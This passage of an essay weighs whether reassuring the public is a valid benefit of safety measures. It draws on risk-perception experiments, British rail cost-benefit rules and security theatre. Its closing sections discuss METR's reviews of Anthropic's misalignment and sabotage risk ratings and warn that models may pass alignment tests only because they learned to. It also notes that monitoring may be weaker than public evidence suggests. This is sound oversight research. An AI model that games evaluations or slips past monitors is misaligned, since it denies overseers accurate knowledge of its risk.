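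Two larger experiments have since failed to replicate most of the effect. In *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?* (2025), Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues gave 1,448 people in Germany and Greece a basic text about mobile phones and health. About half of them also received advice on reducing their exposure. The advice raised only one measure of perceived risk, and only in Germany.

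The same team ran a preregistered experiment, with predictions recorded in advance, on another 2,169 people in the two countries (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2026, *RF-EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*). One group read only basic information. A second also read practical advice on reducing exposure, and a third read the advice plus an explanation of how precaution, which deals with unproven risks, differs from prevention, which deals with known ones. The table gives average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

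| Measure | Basic text | With advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about the fields | 3.31 | 3.44 | 3.61 |
| Danger of phones if you take no precautions | 3.90 | 4.26 | 4.34 |
| Danger of phones if you take precautions | 3.05 | 3.14 | 3.27 |
| Confidence that you can reduce your exposure | 4.54 | 5.08 | 5.09 |
| Trust in radiation authorities | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.37 |

The advice on its own did not significantly raise worry or lower trust. It led people to think phones were more dangerous for anyone who ignored it, which is roughly what safety advice is supposed to do. It also made them more confident that they could protect themselves.

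These experiments don't overturn the earlier one, because their participants read about things they could do themselves, such as keeping calls short or using a headset, whereas the people in Innsbruck read about steps that authorities might take. Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues suggest that personal advice gives people a sense of control, while official measures may leave them feeling dependent on other people's decisions. This is a guess, since nobody in their experiments read about official measures.

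People who read the added explanation were significantly more worried than those who read only the basic text, whereas education had reassured patients with back pain. One likely reason for the difference is that the patients learned about their own condition from someone treating them, while the phone users read an explanation of terminology. The longer text may also have made the subject seem more serious.

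Comparing Greece and Germany gives another reason for caution. Greece has stricter exposure limits than international bodies recommend, while Germany follows the recommendations. Yet in the 2026 experiment, Greek participants reported much more worry than German participants (4.30 against 2.55) and less trust in the authorities. The stricter limits have evidently not removed public worry, but we can't conclude that they caused it, because worry may have led Greece to adopt them in the first place.

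### Showing the reasons for a decision

People may also gain confidence from seeing how somebody reached a decision. In *Cost-benefit analysis can increase trust in decision makers*, Baron and Gurmankin report four web experiments testing whether this holds for cost-benefit analysis, which many people find cold.

The first study had 95 participants and concerned a $50 safety device for cars. On each of 32 screens, two government agencies or two companies made the same decision about the device. One looked only at the device's cost. The other also found out how many injuries it would prevent, and on half of the screens compared it with other safety features. On average, participants said they would trust the more thorough one slightly more with similar decisions. Comparing the device with other features raised trust further, even among participants who disagreed with the decision. If people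 whom the device would have saved from injury sued both, participants would have made the less thorough one pay an average of $504,000 per victim and the more thorough one $440,000.

The second experiment found the same pattern among 102 people judging insurance companies that had to decide whether to cover expensive drugs. Thorough analysis lowered trust for 6% of participants, compared with 2% in the first experiment.

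The third, with 105 participants, asked about morally disputed procedures such as cloning. After learning that researchers had found a procedure could do some good and harm nobody, participants became more willing to give power to an agency that would not ban it. This is weaker evidence about open reasoning, because participants also received good news about the procedure.

In the fourth study, 178 people chose between a treatment that cured more patients and one that cured fewer at a lower cost per life saved. They gave more support to the more cost-effective treatment when voting on national policy or choosing a candidate to trust than when choosing for themselves. An agency may therefore lose less trust than it fears by admitting that a measure costs too much.

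An earlier experiment by Viscusi had suggested the opposite. As Baron and Gurmankin recount, Viscusi asked Americans eligible for jury service about a car company that had decided against improving an electrical system, and people had then burned to death. Participants were just as ready to punish the company if it had first weighed the costs and benefits as if it had not. When the company had put a higher value on human life, they awarded larger damages, apparently because they used that figure as a starting point.

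Baron and Gurmankin reply that about 90% of Viscusi's participants awarded damages whatever the company had done, so an effect would have been hard to detect. Viscusi's participants also each read about only one company, while Baron and Gurmankin's saw a careful decision maker alongside a careless one. People rarely get such a comparison outside the laboratory, and a single company that says it priced human lives may simply sound callous. Baron and Gurmankin argue that people do make the comparison when an agency announces a change in how it decides. Even then, their participants knew that the analysis was genuine, while the public usually has to trust the company's account.

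### Why reassurance may not last

How long relief lasts can decide whether a measure is worth its cost. In Happyville, the laboratory's reports spared each resident 25 days of fear over a year, worth $50,000 in total. If the fear returned to its old level after a month, the reports would spare each resident only about two days, worth about $4,000 in total, a fifth of what the test cost. The town could repeat the test every month, but each test would cost $20,000.

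Confidence can also collapse, even in someone who reasons perfectly well, and people often say that trust is easier to lose than to win. Suppose a person thinks a company's safety tests are equally likely to be thorough or hollow. In this made-up example, the chance of a serious incident in any year is 1% with thorough tests and 10% with hollow ones. A year without an incident is likely either way, so it raises the person's confidence that the tests are thorough only from 50% to about 52%. But a single incident lowers that confidence from 50% to about 9%, because an incident is ten times more likely if the tests are hollow. It would then take about 24 years without an incident to bring confidence back to 50%.

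A weak safety measure can lose people's trust even without an accident. For example, a journalist may discover that the testers spent only one afternoon on it. People may then also lose trust in companies that test thoroughly, if they can't tell which companies those are. An analyst who counts years of reassurance as a benefit of a weak measure should therefore allow for the chance that someone exposes it.

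### What people say and what they do

Most of these studies relied on questionnaires, which can be a poor guide to how much people worry in daily life. Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues describe a survey by Wiedemann's team about the health effects of electromagnetic fields, in which 13% of respondents were concerned and often thought about the subject in daily life. Another 30% expressed concern when asked, but the subject had little place in their lives. The question itself may have prompted their worry, in which case a measure that lowered their reported concern would have relieved very little fear.

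People's behavior can also change without a change in the feelings they report. In Rolfe and Burton's trials, tested patients reported about as much worry as the others but went back to the doctor less often. The tests may have reassured them in a way that the questionnaires missed, or the patients may have decided that another visit would achieve nothing. Counting a safety measure's effect on other people's behavior as a benefit requires observing that behavior, because a rise or fall in the trust they report doesn't establish the effect.

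### Public trust in AI

Americans are not confident about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 adults in late September, found that 64% thought the technology was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Only 31% approved of how President Trump was handling AI. Twenty-three percent said the Democrats would handle it better and 21% said the Republicans would, while 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. About eight in ten thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

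By then California's SB 53 had been in force for almost nine months and twelve companies had published safety frameworks. The poll doesn't show that these measures failed to reassure anyone. Many respondents had probably never heard of them, and some might have been more worried without them. A single poll can't separate the effect of a law from everything else that happened in the same year. A person can also think that AI is moving too fast because of jobs rather than safety. The figures on trust concern politicians, and someone who trusts neither party might still trust an independent laboratory.

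Research on medicine and mobile phones suggests how people might respond to AI safety measures, though AI may turn out differently. A one-line announcement that outside testers found nothing wrong with a new model resembles a normal X-ray result, and any relief it brings may be brief. The relief could be even briefer because companies often replace their models, and a clean result for one model is weak evidence about the next. A report that explains what the testers tried and what their findings mean for ordinary users is closer to the education that reassured patients with back pain. It would probably work better coming from someone readers already trust, and many Americans don't currently trust politicians.

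Frontier safety frameworks might alarm people, as the precautions did in Innsbruck. Someone who reads that a company has rules for a model that could help make biological weapons may not have known such a model was possible. The effect could be weaker for AI, because people who already take the danger seriously learn less from a precaution against it. But the public also hears a mixed message, because some leaders of the companies building the most capable models are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, as Ortutay and Sanders note.

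Measures that people can use themselves are more likely to reassure them. A setting that lets parents limit what a chatbot discusses with their child resembles the advice on phone use, which made people feel more able to protect themselves without reducing their trust in the authorities. But it wouldn't address the larger dangers, because households can't switch off a model that belongs to someone else. For those dangers, the most promising approach is to publish the reasons for a decision, including the alternatives the company rejected. However, Baron and Gurmankin's results may depend on readers having a worse decision maker for comparison.

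An experiment could test these guesses. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about the same AI model with no safety measure, with a bare announcement that it had passed an outside test, or with a full account of the test and its limits. Each person should see only one version, as in ordinary life. Researchers should ask about trust that day and again two months later, and record whether people go on to use the model for sensitive matters such as medical questions.

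## Who may count public concern: the operator, the business or the government

In 2008 Britain's railway companies agreed that when a measure reassures people, whether that is a reason to adopt it depends on who is deciding and what they are deciding. The Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), the industry's safety body, published this position as *Taking Safe Decisions*.

The companies wanted a clear rule partly because they feared that anxiety about accidents was making the railway spend too much. RSSB's *Why safety management needs to be evidence based* reports that a series of accidents and the collapse of Railtrack, which had owned the tracks, had shaken confidence in rail safety by the mid-2000s. The law was also unclear about how much safety was enough. Jack, in *Railway industry guidance on managing risks*, adds that companies worried about unfair enforcement if politicians pressured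 the regulator after a major crash. Jack was a director of RSSB, so both accounts come from the industry.

The rule deals with *societal concern*, meaning public anxiety about a risk. This anxiety may not match the size of the risk and can change considerably after an accident. An operator leaves societal concern out when working out what its legal safety duty requires. The same company may consider it when making a commercial decision, because nervous passengers can cost it money. A government may act on it because voters have given it a mandate.

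### The safety account

Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The leading interpretation of that phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned a miner who died when an unsupported roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith said that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk being the smaller. A measure that costs somewhat more than its benefit is therefore still compulsory, although an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it.

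ORR's *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2025), which guides inspectors at the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, treats what a company can afford as irrelevant to whether it must adopt a safeguard. *So far as is reasonably practicable*, from New Zealand's transport agency, NZTA, goes further and says a company that can't afford a proportionate safeguard should not carry on the activity.

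Most everyday decisions need no arithmetic, because operators can follow good practice or rely on experience. For harder ones, RSSB's *Risk management* gives a simple sum:

safety benefit = F × V

F is the number of deaths the measure should avert on average, with injuries counted as fractions of a death (one-tenth for a major injury). V is the value of preventing a fatality, which officials base on willingness to pay. In 2002 a minister put it at £1.14 million for both road and rail (Hansard, 2002). It was about £1.6 million when Jack wrote, and RSSB now updates it every year.

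Suppose a measure costs £10 million and would avert two deaths. If averting each death is valued at £1.6 million, the safety benefit is £3.2 million, and the cost is about three times that. The courts have never fixed a multiple for gross disproportion, so it is debatable whether this cost qualifies. Arup's *Costs and Benefits of Safety Interventions* (2025), a review for ORR and the infrastructure company Network Rail, collected the multiples that different organisations use. The table applies three of them to the example.

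| Multiple | Who uses it | Most an operator must spend to avert two deaths | Is the £10 million measure compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Health and Safety Executive, for low risks to the public | £6.4 million | No |
| 3 | British high-speed and non-mainline railways | £9.6 million | No, but only just |
| 10 | Health and Safety Executive, for high risks to the public | £32 million | Yes |

The middle answer changes to yes if V exceeds about £1.67 million, and the yearly updates have almost certainly carried it past that.

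*Taking Safe Decisions* doesn't use a fixed multiple. Jack treats the word "gross" as an allowance for uncertainty. The operator values each death at V, then considers how wrong its risk estimate might be. At £1.6 million a death, the £10 million measure would pay for itself if it averted slightly more than six deaths. The best estimate is two, whether the measure prevents falls or collisions. Falls on station stairs happen often enough to provide good data, so an operator could probably rule out a figure above six. Collisions are much less predictable. Jack compares the crashes at Southall and Ladbroke Grove in the late 1990s, which were similar in many ways but killed 7 and 31 people. An operator might therefore have to buy the measure if it prevents collisions but not if it prevents falls.

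### Settled values and passing fears

The public still influences the safety account, because V comes from asking people what they would pay. The industry argues that V reflects people's settled values, whereas anxiety after a crash is a reaction to events. But if people consistently thought it worse to die in a large crash or a fire, V ought to be higher for those deaths.

Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Assessment of the Value for Preventing a Fatality (VPF) (T616 Report)*, tested this in June 2006 with a representative sample of 1,033 people. They asked how many deaths of one kind a safety improvement would have to prevent to be as worthwhile as one that prevented a given number of ordinary passenger deaths, each in a separate accident. Someone who said that preventing ten trespassers' deaths was as worthwhile as preventing two passengers' deaths valued preventing a trespasser's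 death at one-fifth as much as preventing a passenger's.

The median respondent gave a death in a multiple-fatality accident the same value as an ordinary one, whether the cause was a signal failure or a fire in a tunnel. The mean was higher, at 1.28 times the ordinary value for the signal failure and 1.12 times for the fire. Jack reports only that the value was no higher, which is true of the median but not the mean. The choice between them matters because cost-benefit analysts normally add up what everyone would pay, which supports using the mean, while the median is closer to the result of a vote. The difference would change few decisions, though. Raising V by 28% increases the benefit of the £10 million measure from £3.2 million to £4.1 million.

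Respondents did distinguish sharply between deaths on other grounds. They gave the deaths of adults who behaved irresponsibly, such as vandals on the track, about 40% of the ordinary value, and Covey and colleagues recommended using that figure. A stable public preference can therefore count in a safety assessment even if many people would find it harsh.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, doesn't fully accept the industry's position. In the guidance that Arup quotes, HSE argues that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each, and that judgements of gross disproportion should always reflect this. The 2006 survey only weakly supports that view for train accidents, and it can't show whether the view holds for other kinds of disaster.

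### The business account

A company may do more than the law requires. RSSB's *Taking Safe Decisions worked examples* include a company that did so to reduce the risk to its reputation after failures in a component called the final drive. Australia's railways use much the same division. RISSB's *Safe Decisions Guideline* (2019) excludes societal concern from the legal test but recognises that it can affect an organisation's reputation.

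Suppose the £10 million measure would persuade nervous passengers to keep travelling, and their fares are worth £8 million. In the business account, the company would pay a net £2 million to avert two deaths, and it might well go ahead.

If the company put those fares in the safety account, however, the measure's net cost would fall to £2 million, less than its £3.2 million benefit, and the company would have a legal duty to adopt it. That duty would result from passengers' anxiety, since the measure would prevent no more deaths than before. ORR lets operators subtract some savings from a measure's cost, such as the cost of repairs that it makes unnecessary. It also counts revenue that an operator loses because a measure slows trains down. But its examples of savings don't include fares from passengers who feel safer, and adding them would defeat the purpose of leaving concern out.

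Public concern could also influence safety requirements through good practice, which operators have to follow. If every company adopted a measure to calm its passengers, people might start to see it as good practice and therefore as legally required. ORR partly guards against this by distinguishing good practice from what the industry generally does. It adds that a company's decision to go further for commercial reasons does not necessarily change what is reasonably practicable.

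Another of ORR's rules is that a company undertaking a scheme for business reasons should include any reasonably practicable safety improvements. For example, a station refurbishment meant to attract customers might have to include better lighting on the stairs.

### The government account and train protection

Jack's example of a government decision is the Railway Safety Regulations 1999, which required a form of train protection, equipment that automatically brakes a train if, for instance, it passes a red signal, across the main network. A cost-benefit analysis did not support the view that the ordinary safety duty required this equipment. The regulations made that analysis irrelevant to operators, because a company can't escape a specific legal requirement by arguing that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit.

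Jack uses the case to show that governments can and do respond to societal concern. The evidence is limited, because the analysis he cites dates from 2003, four years after the regulations, and he doesn't show that concern persuaded ministers, who may have judged the risk differently. The government made the regulations in August 1999, and two months later a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, causing a crash that killed 31 people. The crash shows how uncertain such estimates are, though it doesn't prove the analysis wrong, since a sound estimate already allows for rare disasters.

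An electoral mandate gives a government the authority to act on public concern, but it doesn't make every such decision a good one. If other safety measures could avert a death for £1.6 million, the £10 million in the earlier example would avert about six deaths if spent on them, instead of two. Ministers who choose the reassuring measure are accepting about four extra deaths, and voters can judge that choice only if they know about it.

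After the government had acted, operators went back to their own test, which weighed risk against cost. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (Godfrey and Hines, 2026) gives examples from Network Rail. After two passenger trains collided at Salisbury, investigators asked it to reconsider whether to modify existing train protection equipment. Network Rail decided that the changes were not reasonably practicable and would not have dealt with poor grip between wheels and rails, a risk the investigation had identified. After one train derailed and another hit a fallen tree, it accepted recommendations on managing vegetation because the safety benefit outweighed the cost. All these accidents could have alarmed the public, but Network Rail gave risk and cost as its reasons.

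The rule on societal concern still applies. In its 2025 guidance, ORR tells inspectors that operators need not consider the social and political response to an accident with many deaths, because that is a matter for government and regulators. Godfrey and Hines (2025) explain in *ORR's review of approaches to assessing the costs and benefits* that ORR withdrew its separate guidance on cost-benefit analysis in the same year so that the industry could rely on RSSB's.

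### Reassurance without tighter controls

The railway rule allows governments to act on concern but gives them little help in deciding when they should. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005) offers a method. Officials first have experts assess the risk, then assess public concern separately. They score concern from 1 to 5 on each of six indicators:

- how familiar people are with the risk
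- how well they understand its causes
- whether its effects seem fair
- how much they fear the harm
- how much control they have over their exposure
- how far they trust those in charge

The scores help officials match their response to the source of the concern, but they don't determine the decision. Better information may help if people are worried because they don't understand a risk. If they distrust the regulator, a leaflet from the regulator probably won't help, and HM Treasury suggests that a trusted third party may be better placed to inform them.

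HM Treasury advises that when people fear something much more than the evidence warrants, tighter controls may be unnecessary but action may still be needed "to provide reassurance". This fits the calculations for Happyville, where a cheap test was better value than an expensive treatment plant. One of HM Treasury's examples is a 2002 public meeting in Birmingham, where Britain's radiation protection board discussed the electromagnetic fields around power lines. An independent chairman ran the meeting, and the board used what it learned there in its recommendations on exposure.

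When a measure that would reassure people is expensive, HM Treasury tells officials to look first for a cheaper way to achieve the same result. If there isn't one, they may ask the public whether the spending is justified, perhaps showing what else the money could pay for. If people remain concerned and appear to accept the cost, that may be a legitimate reason to spend more. Officials should publish the reason and review the decision periodically, because opinion can change. They should check afterwards whether concern has fallen.

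For the £10 million measure, a minister would have to explain why the government was paying £5 million for each death averted. HM Treasury's benchmark was £1 million to £1.5 million in 2002 prices. Public worry would not be enough to justify the spending if the minister had neither tried explaining the risk nor asked people how they would rather spend the money.

The guidance is old but appears to remain in force. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* still included it in November 2025. In February 2026 the UK government replaced the previous editions of *The Green Book*, its main manual for assessing policies, with a new one that still relies on a wider collection of supplementary guidance.

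### Three accounts for an AI company

An AI company could sort its reasons for a safety measure in the same way. The table does this for the opening example, an outside test of a new model.

| Account | What may count in favour of the test | What stays out |
|---|---|---|
| The company's safety case | Evidence about what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold | Relief among customers or voters that a test took place |
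| The company's business case | Sales to customers who would otherwise have stayed away | Relief among people who will never affect its income |
| A legislature's decision | Harm prevented, and public concern if legislators publish their reasons and the cost | Concern that a cheaper step would relieve |

A safety case assesses whether a system is safe enough, while the British legal test determines whether the operator should do more. Excluding public concern makes sense for both. For example, a survey showing that 80% of people trust a company is not evidence that its model can't help someone make a weapon.

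In the earlier cost-benefit example, the $5 million test passed only when reassurance was added to its $4 million safety benefit. Under the British rule, the company would have to pay for the test even if reassurance counted for nothing, because a cost 1.25 times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. A tougher standard for refusing safety measures can therefore require some measures that would otherwise pass only with reassurance included, without anyone having to put a price on public feeling.

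Now suppose the test lowers the chance of a billion-dollar accident only from 1% to 0.96%. The expected loss falls by $400,000, less than a twelfth of what the test costs. The safety account would almost certainly not require the test. If the test brought in $6 million of extra profit from reassured customers, the company would buy it for business reasons, and should say so instead of presenting it as a major safety measure. A legislature could still make the test compulsory, but it should tell the public how little risk the test removes.

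ORR's rule about commercial schemes would also be useful here, because it would require a company that commissions a one-day test mainly for publicity to consider whether a longer test could catch more faults at a reasonable cost. The distinction between good practice and general practice matters too, since AI laws draw heavily on frameworks that companies wrote themselves. A measure that companies adopted to reassure customers could otherwise become a legal requirement without anyone checking whether it reduces risk.

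### Where the railway model fits badly

AI companies have no settled equivalent of the duty in *Edwards*. California's SB 53, for example, doesn't set a general test of how much safety is enough. Without such a test, much of what a company does is voluntary, and it can choose whether to keep a safety account. Many of the harms also have no agreed price. An analyst can borrow the value that transport analysts use for preventing a death, but has no similar value to borrow for preventing a loss of human control over AI systems.

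Estimating the probabilities is harder still. RSSB has modelled railway risks for more than 20 years, but Jack acknowledges that rare collisions provide little data. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. If gross disproportion is an allowance for uncertainty, the allowance for AI would have to be very large, and it could then justify almost any precaution. HM Treasury accepts that cost-benefit analysis is less helpful when probabilities are unknown, and recommends involving the people affected in the decision.

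The three accounts don't depend entirely on precise figures, though. A company can separate evidence of safety from commercial motives without quantifying either. Railways also manage with imperfect figures. In 2025 Godfrey and Hines found that companies tested reasonable practicability inconsistently, and Arup found that Network Rail had no clear view of which multiple to use except at level crossings.

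A more serious problem is that a government may never take up the concern that companies leave out. A British operator can ignore public anxiety partly because ministers are there to respond to it. If legislators are deadlocked, or afraid of driving an industry away, people's concern may count only when it affects a company's sales, which would favour customers over everyone else. An elected government may also consider a concern and reject it, which is legitimate even if many voters dislike the decision. But people in other countries have no vote. Rail passengers in Britain can help choose the government that regulates their trains, while someone in Kenya has no say over the laws that govern an AI company in California.

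Public anxiety is still not evidence about a model's safety, so there is no reason to include it in the safety case. But the points above weaken the assurance that someone else will deal with that anxiety. A company that wanted to respond could publish its reasoning and consult people outside its customer base, as HM Treasury advises governments to do, and record the cost as voluntary spending.

Railways also differ from AI in who gets hurt. Jack distinguishes societal concern from *societal risk*, the danger of a catastrophe that physically harms a large section of the population, such as the people living around a nuclear power station. He considers societal risk unhelpful for railways because a train crash is unlikely to injure large numbers of people nearby. An AI-assisted pandemic could kill millions who had never used the model. The nuclear industry is a better guide to such dangers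 than the railways, and Arup reports that Britain's nuclear regulator suggests a multiple of 10 for high risks.

A higher multiple gives more weight to physical harm and would apply even if the public were calm, so using one is different from counting fear. HSE blurs this distinction by justifying the extra weight partly by society's aversion to large accidents. It also tells its staff that they may need to consider how the public feels about a risk in policy work and some work on high hazards. The railway companies' strict exclusion of public concern is therefore not the only British approach, and it has the least support when applied to the kind of catastrophe that people most fear from AI.

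## Confidence that is backed by evidence

A safety case leaves out public feeling, but it still has to give confidence to the regulator who reads it to decide whether to rely on a system. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim in such situations should be well-placed trust rather than more trust. In her 2013 talk *What We Don't Understand About Trust*, she pointed out that the investors Bernard Madoff defrauded had trusted him a great deal, and they would have been better off trusting him less.

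O'Neill judges trustworthiness by competence, honesty and reliability, always in relation to a particular task. She might trust a schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, a company might deserve trust to handle its customers' credit card details but not to decide whether its own model is dangerous. A poll that measures only general trust in AI companies can't show this difference.

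On this view, an organisation can only be trustworthy and give people evidence to judge whether it is, because they decide whether to trust it. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, O'Neill warned that publishing more information isn't enough by itself, because people who can't check or understand it may end up more confused. Useful evidence will also sometimes lower people's confidence, as when an outside test finds a serious fault.

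### Feeling safe and being safe

The security technologist Bruce Schneier describes security as both a reality and a feeling, and either can exist without the other.

| | The danger is small | The danger is large |
|---|---|---|
| People feel safe | Warranted confidence | False reassurance |
| People feel unsafe | Needless fear, as in Happyville | Warranted fear |

*Security theatre* means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Schneier, who popularised the term, usually uses it as a criticism, but his 2007 essay *In Praise of Security Theater* defends some of these measures. Some American hospitals put electronic bracelets on newborn babies, which set off an alarm if anyone takes a baby out of the ward. Schneier calculated that a baby had about a one-in-375,000 chance of being abducted from a hospital, so the bracelets could prevent very little harm. But they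 were cheap, and they let parents relax when a nurse took the baby away. He similarly defended the tamper-resistant packaging that drug companies introduced after someone poisoned Tylenol capsules in 1982. A determined poisoner could get round the seals, but people were far more afraid of poisoning than they needed to be, and the seals made their fear more proportionate to the risk.

The defence works only in the left-hand column of the table, where the danger is small. In a hospital where abductions were common, the same bracelet would replace parents' warranted fear with false reassurance, and they might stop watching the door. Anyone who uses theatre therefore has to know already that the danger is small. They can't learn this from the theatre itself, because it would soothe people equally well if the danger were large.

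O'Neill's standard is also stricter than Schneier's. Parents who relax because of the bracelet are right that their baby is safe, but for a poor reason. If abductions became common, they would have no way of noticing that their confidence was no longer justified. This may not matter much when a risk is stable and well measured, but it matters a good deal for AI because each new model can change the danger.

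### What a test is worth

Evidence has a value of its own because it can change a decision. Suppose a company has a model that is dangerous with a probability of 10%. Releasing it brings a benefit of 20 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous, in millions of dollars, say. Holding it back brings nothing. If the company releases the model without testing it, the average result is:

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8

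Now suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and the company holds back any model the test flags. There are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model passes and the company releases it | 85.5% | +20 |
| Safe model gets a false flag and the company holds it back | 4.5% | 0 |
| Dangerous model gets a flag and the company holds it back | 8% | 0 |
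| Dangerous model passes and the company releases it | 2% | −100 |

The average result is now 0.855 × 20 − 0.02 × 100 = 15.1, so the test is worth 7.1. Stopping dangerous models saves 8, and holding back safe ones by mistake loses 0.9. The company should pay up to 7.1 for the test, including the cost of any delay.

If the company would release the model regardless of the result, the average stays at 8 and the test has no value. A pass would still raise a well-informed person's confidence in the model's safety from 90% to 97.7%. The public might feel much better, but the company would have released the same models and caused the same accidents.

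A test can also be worthless to a company that takes it seriously. If only 1% of models are dangerous, a flagged model still has only a 14% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it brings an average gain of about 3, so the company would be right to go ahead. With these payoffs, a flag should stop a release only if it raises the chance of danger above one in six, or about 17%.

The same figures count against a common argument for testing, that it will make the public more confident. A pass raises confidence to 97.7%, but one time in eight the test flags the model and confidence drops to 36%. The average of the two, weighted by how often each happens, is 90%, the same as before the test. On average, an honest test doesn't raise the confidence of people who understand how accurate it is. Someone who promises that it will is counting on people to misread the result, unless they know something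 reassuring that the public doesn't or expect the company to fix whatever the testers find.

### When a passed test does harm

In the examples so far, the only loss from a useless test has been the cost of running it. A useless test can do more harm if people give up some other protection when a model passes. Suppose the company could also monitor how people use the model after release. Monitoring costs 2 for each model released and halves the average loss from a dangerous model to 50 by catching trouble early. The table compares a strong test, which catches 80% of dangerous models, with a weak one, which catches 20%. Both wrongly flag 5% of safe models.

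| | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 8.0 | 11.0 |
| Weak test | 9.1 | 11.2 |
| Strong test | 15.1 | 14.4 |

The weak test is slightly better than no test as long as the monitoring continues. But if the company stops monitoring because a model passes, the average result falls from 11.0 without a test to 9.1, even though the test catches some dangerous models and nobody lies about the result. With these figures, any test that catches fewer than 39% of dangerous models does more harm than good if it replaces monitoring.

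After a model passes a strong test, dropping the monitoring is the right decision. Monitoring costs 2 and saves 50 if a released model turns out to be dangerous, so it is worth paying for only if the chance of danger is above 4%. That chance is 2.3% after a pass on the strong test and 8.6% after a pass on the weak one. Warranted confidence can therefore save money that people would otherwise spend on a redundant precaution. The damage comes from treating a weak test as a strong one, and readers of a press release that reports only a pass can't tell which test the model passed.

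Confidence in a safety measure may lead people at other organizations to relax. Many people know that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, filters requests that could help someone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months those filters did not cover exchanges with the company's contractors. A biosecurity official who knew only that the filters existed might reasonably have put their effort elsewhere. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, which would have lowered such an official's confidence to about the level the evidence supported.

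### METR's review of Anthropic's risk rating

The disclosure came in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August and which covers its models up to mid-July. Among other things, Anthropic assessed the danger from *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low, which was less reassuring than its earlier ratings. In October 2025, for example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". Because the process can produce a worse rating than last time, it can at least inform people.

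Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, three members of the evaluation group METR, then checked the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

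METR and Anthropic reached the same rating, but their agreement may be only weak evidence that Anthropic's methods are reliable. A calculation with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose an observer is already 95% sure that the risk is low because of the limits on what the models can do. Suppose too that Anthropic's methods would produce a "low" rating 95% of the time if the risk were low and 70% of the time if it were high. Seeing the rating would then raise the observer's confidence only to 96.3%. If the methods produced a "low" rating only 10% of the time when the risk was high, the observer's confidence would rise to 99.4%. In the first case, almost all of that confidence comes from the models' limited abilities, and those limits will not last.

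METR (2026) had reached a similar position in the spring, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, might sabotage people's work. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, and added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are evidence, but nobody can have it before a release, when the decision has to be made. It also does little to rule out a model that would misbehave only when the stakes were higher.

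Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it asked for no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The published criticism suggests that Anthropic did not use the veto to protect its image in this case, but readers of published reviews can't know what a company with a veto might have blocked.

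The reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even careful readers who believed exactly what the public report supported would have been too confident in that monitoring, because they had not seen those examples.

Secrecy caused more difficulty in November, when METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but explained that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence behind them on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement without being able to check the evidence. By O'Neill's standard, such trust can still be well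 placed if people have grounds to think METR competent, honest and reliable. METR helped by listing the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that people are discussing audits of AI companies before the science can support them. An auditor needs a claim that evidence could disprove, and companies do not yet make structured, checkable claims about losing control of their models. There are also no settled methods for measuring the danger. A model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to do well on such tests. If Cotra is right, even an honest outside auditor's approval would reassure people more than it should.

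### The case that the frameworks are overconfident

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a broader charge. MIRI expects advanced AI to end in disaster unless developers stop. The paper examines the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dating from December 2023 to March 2025.

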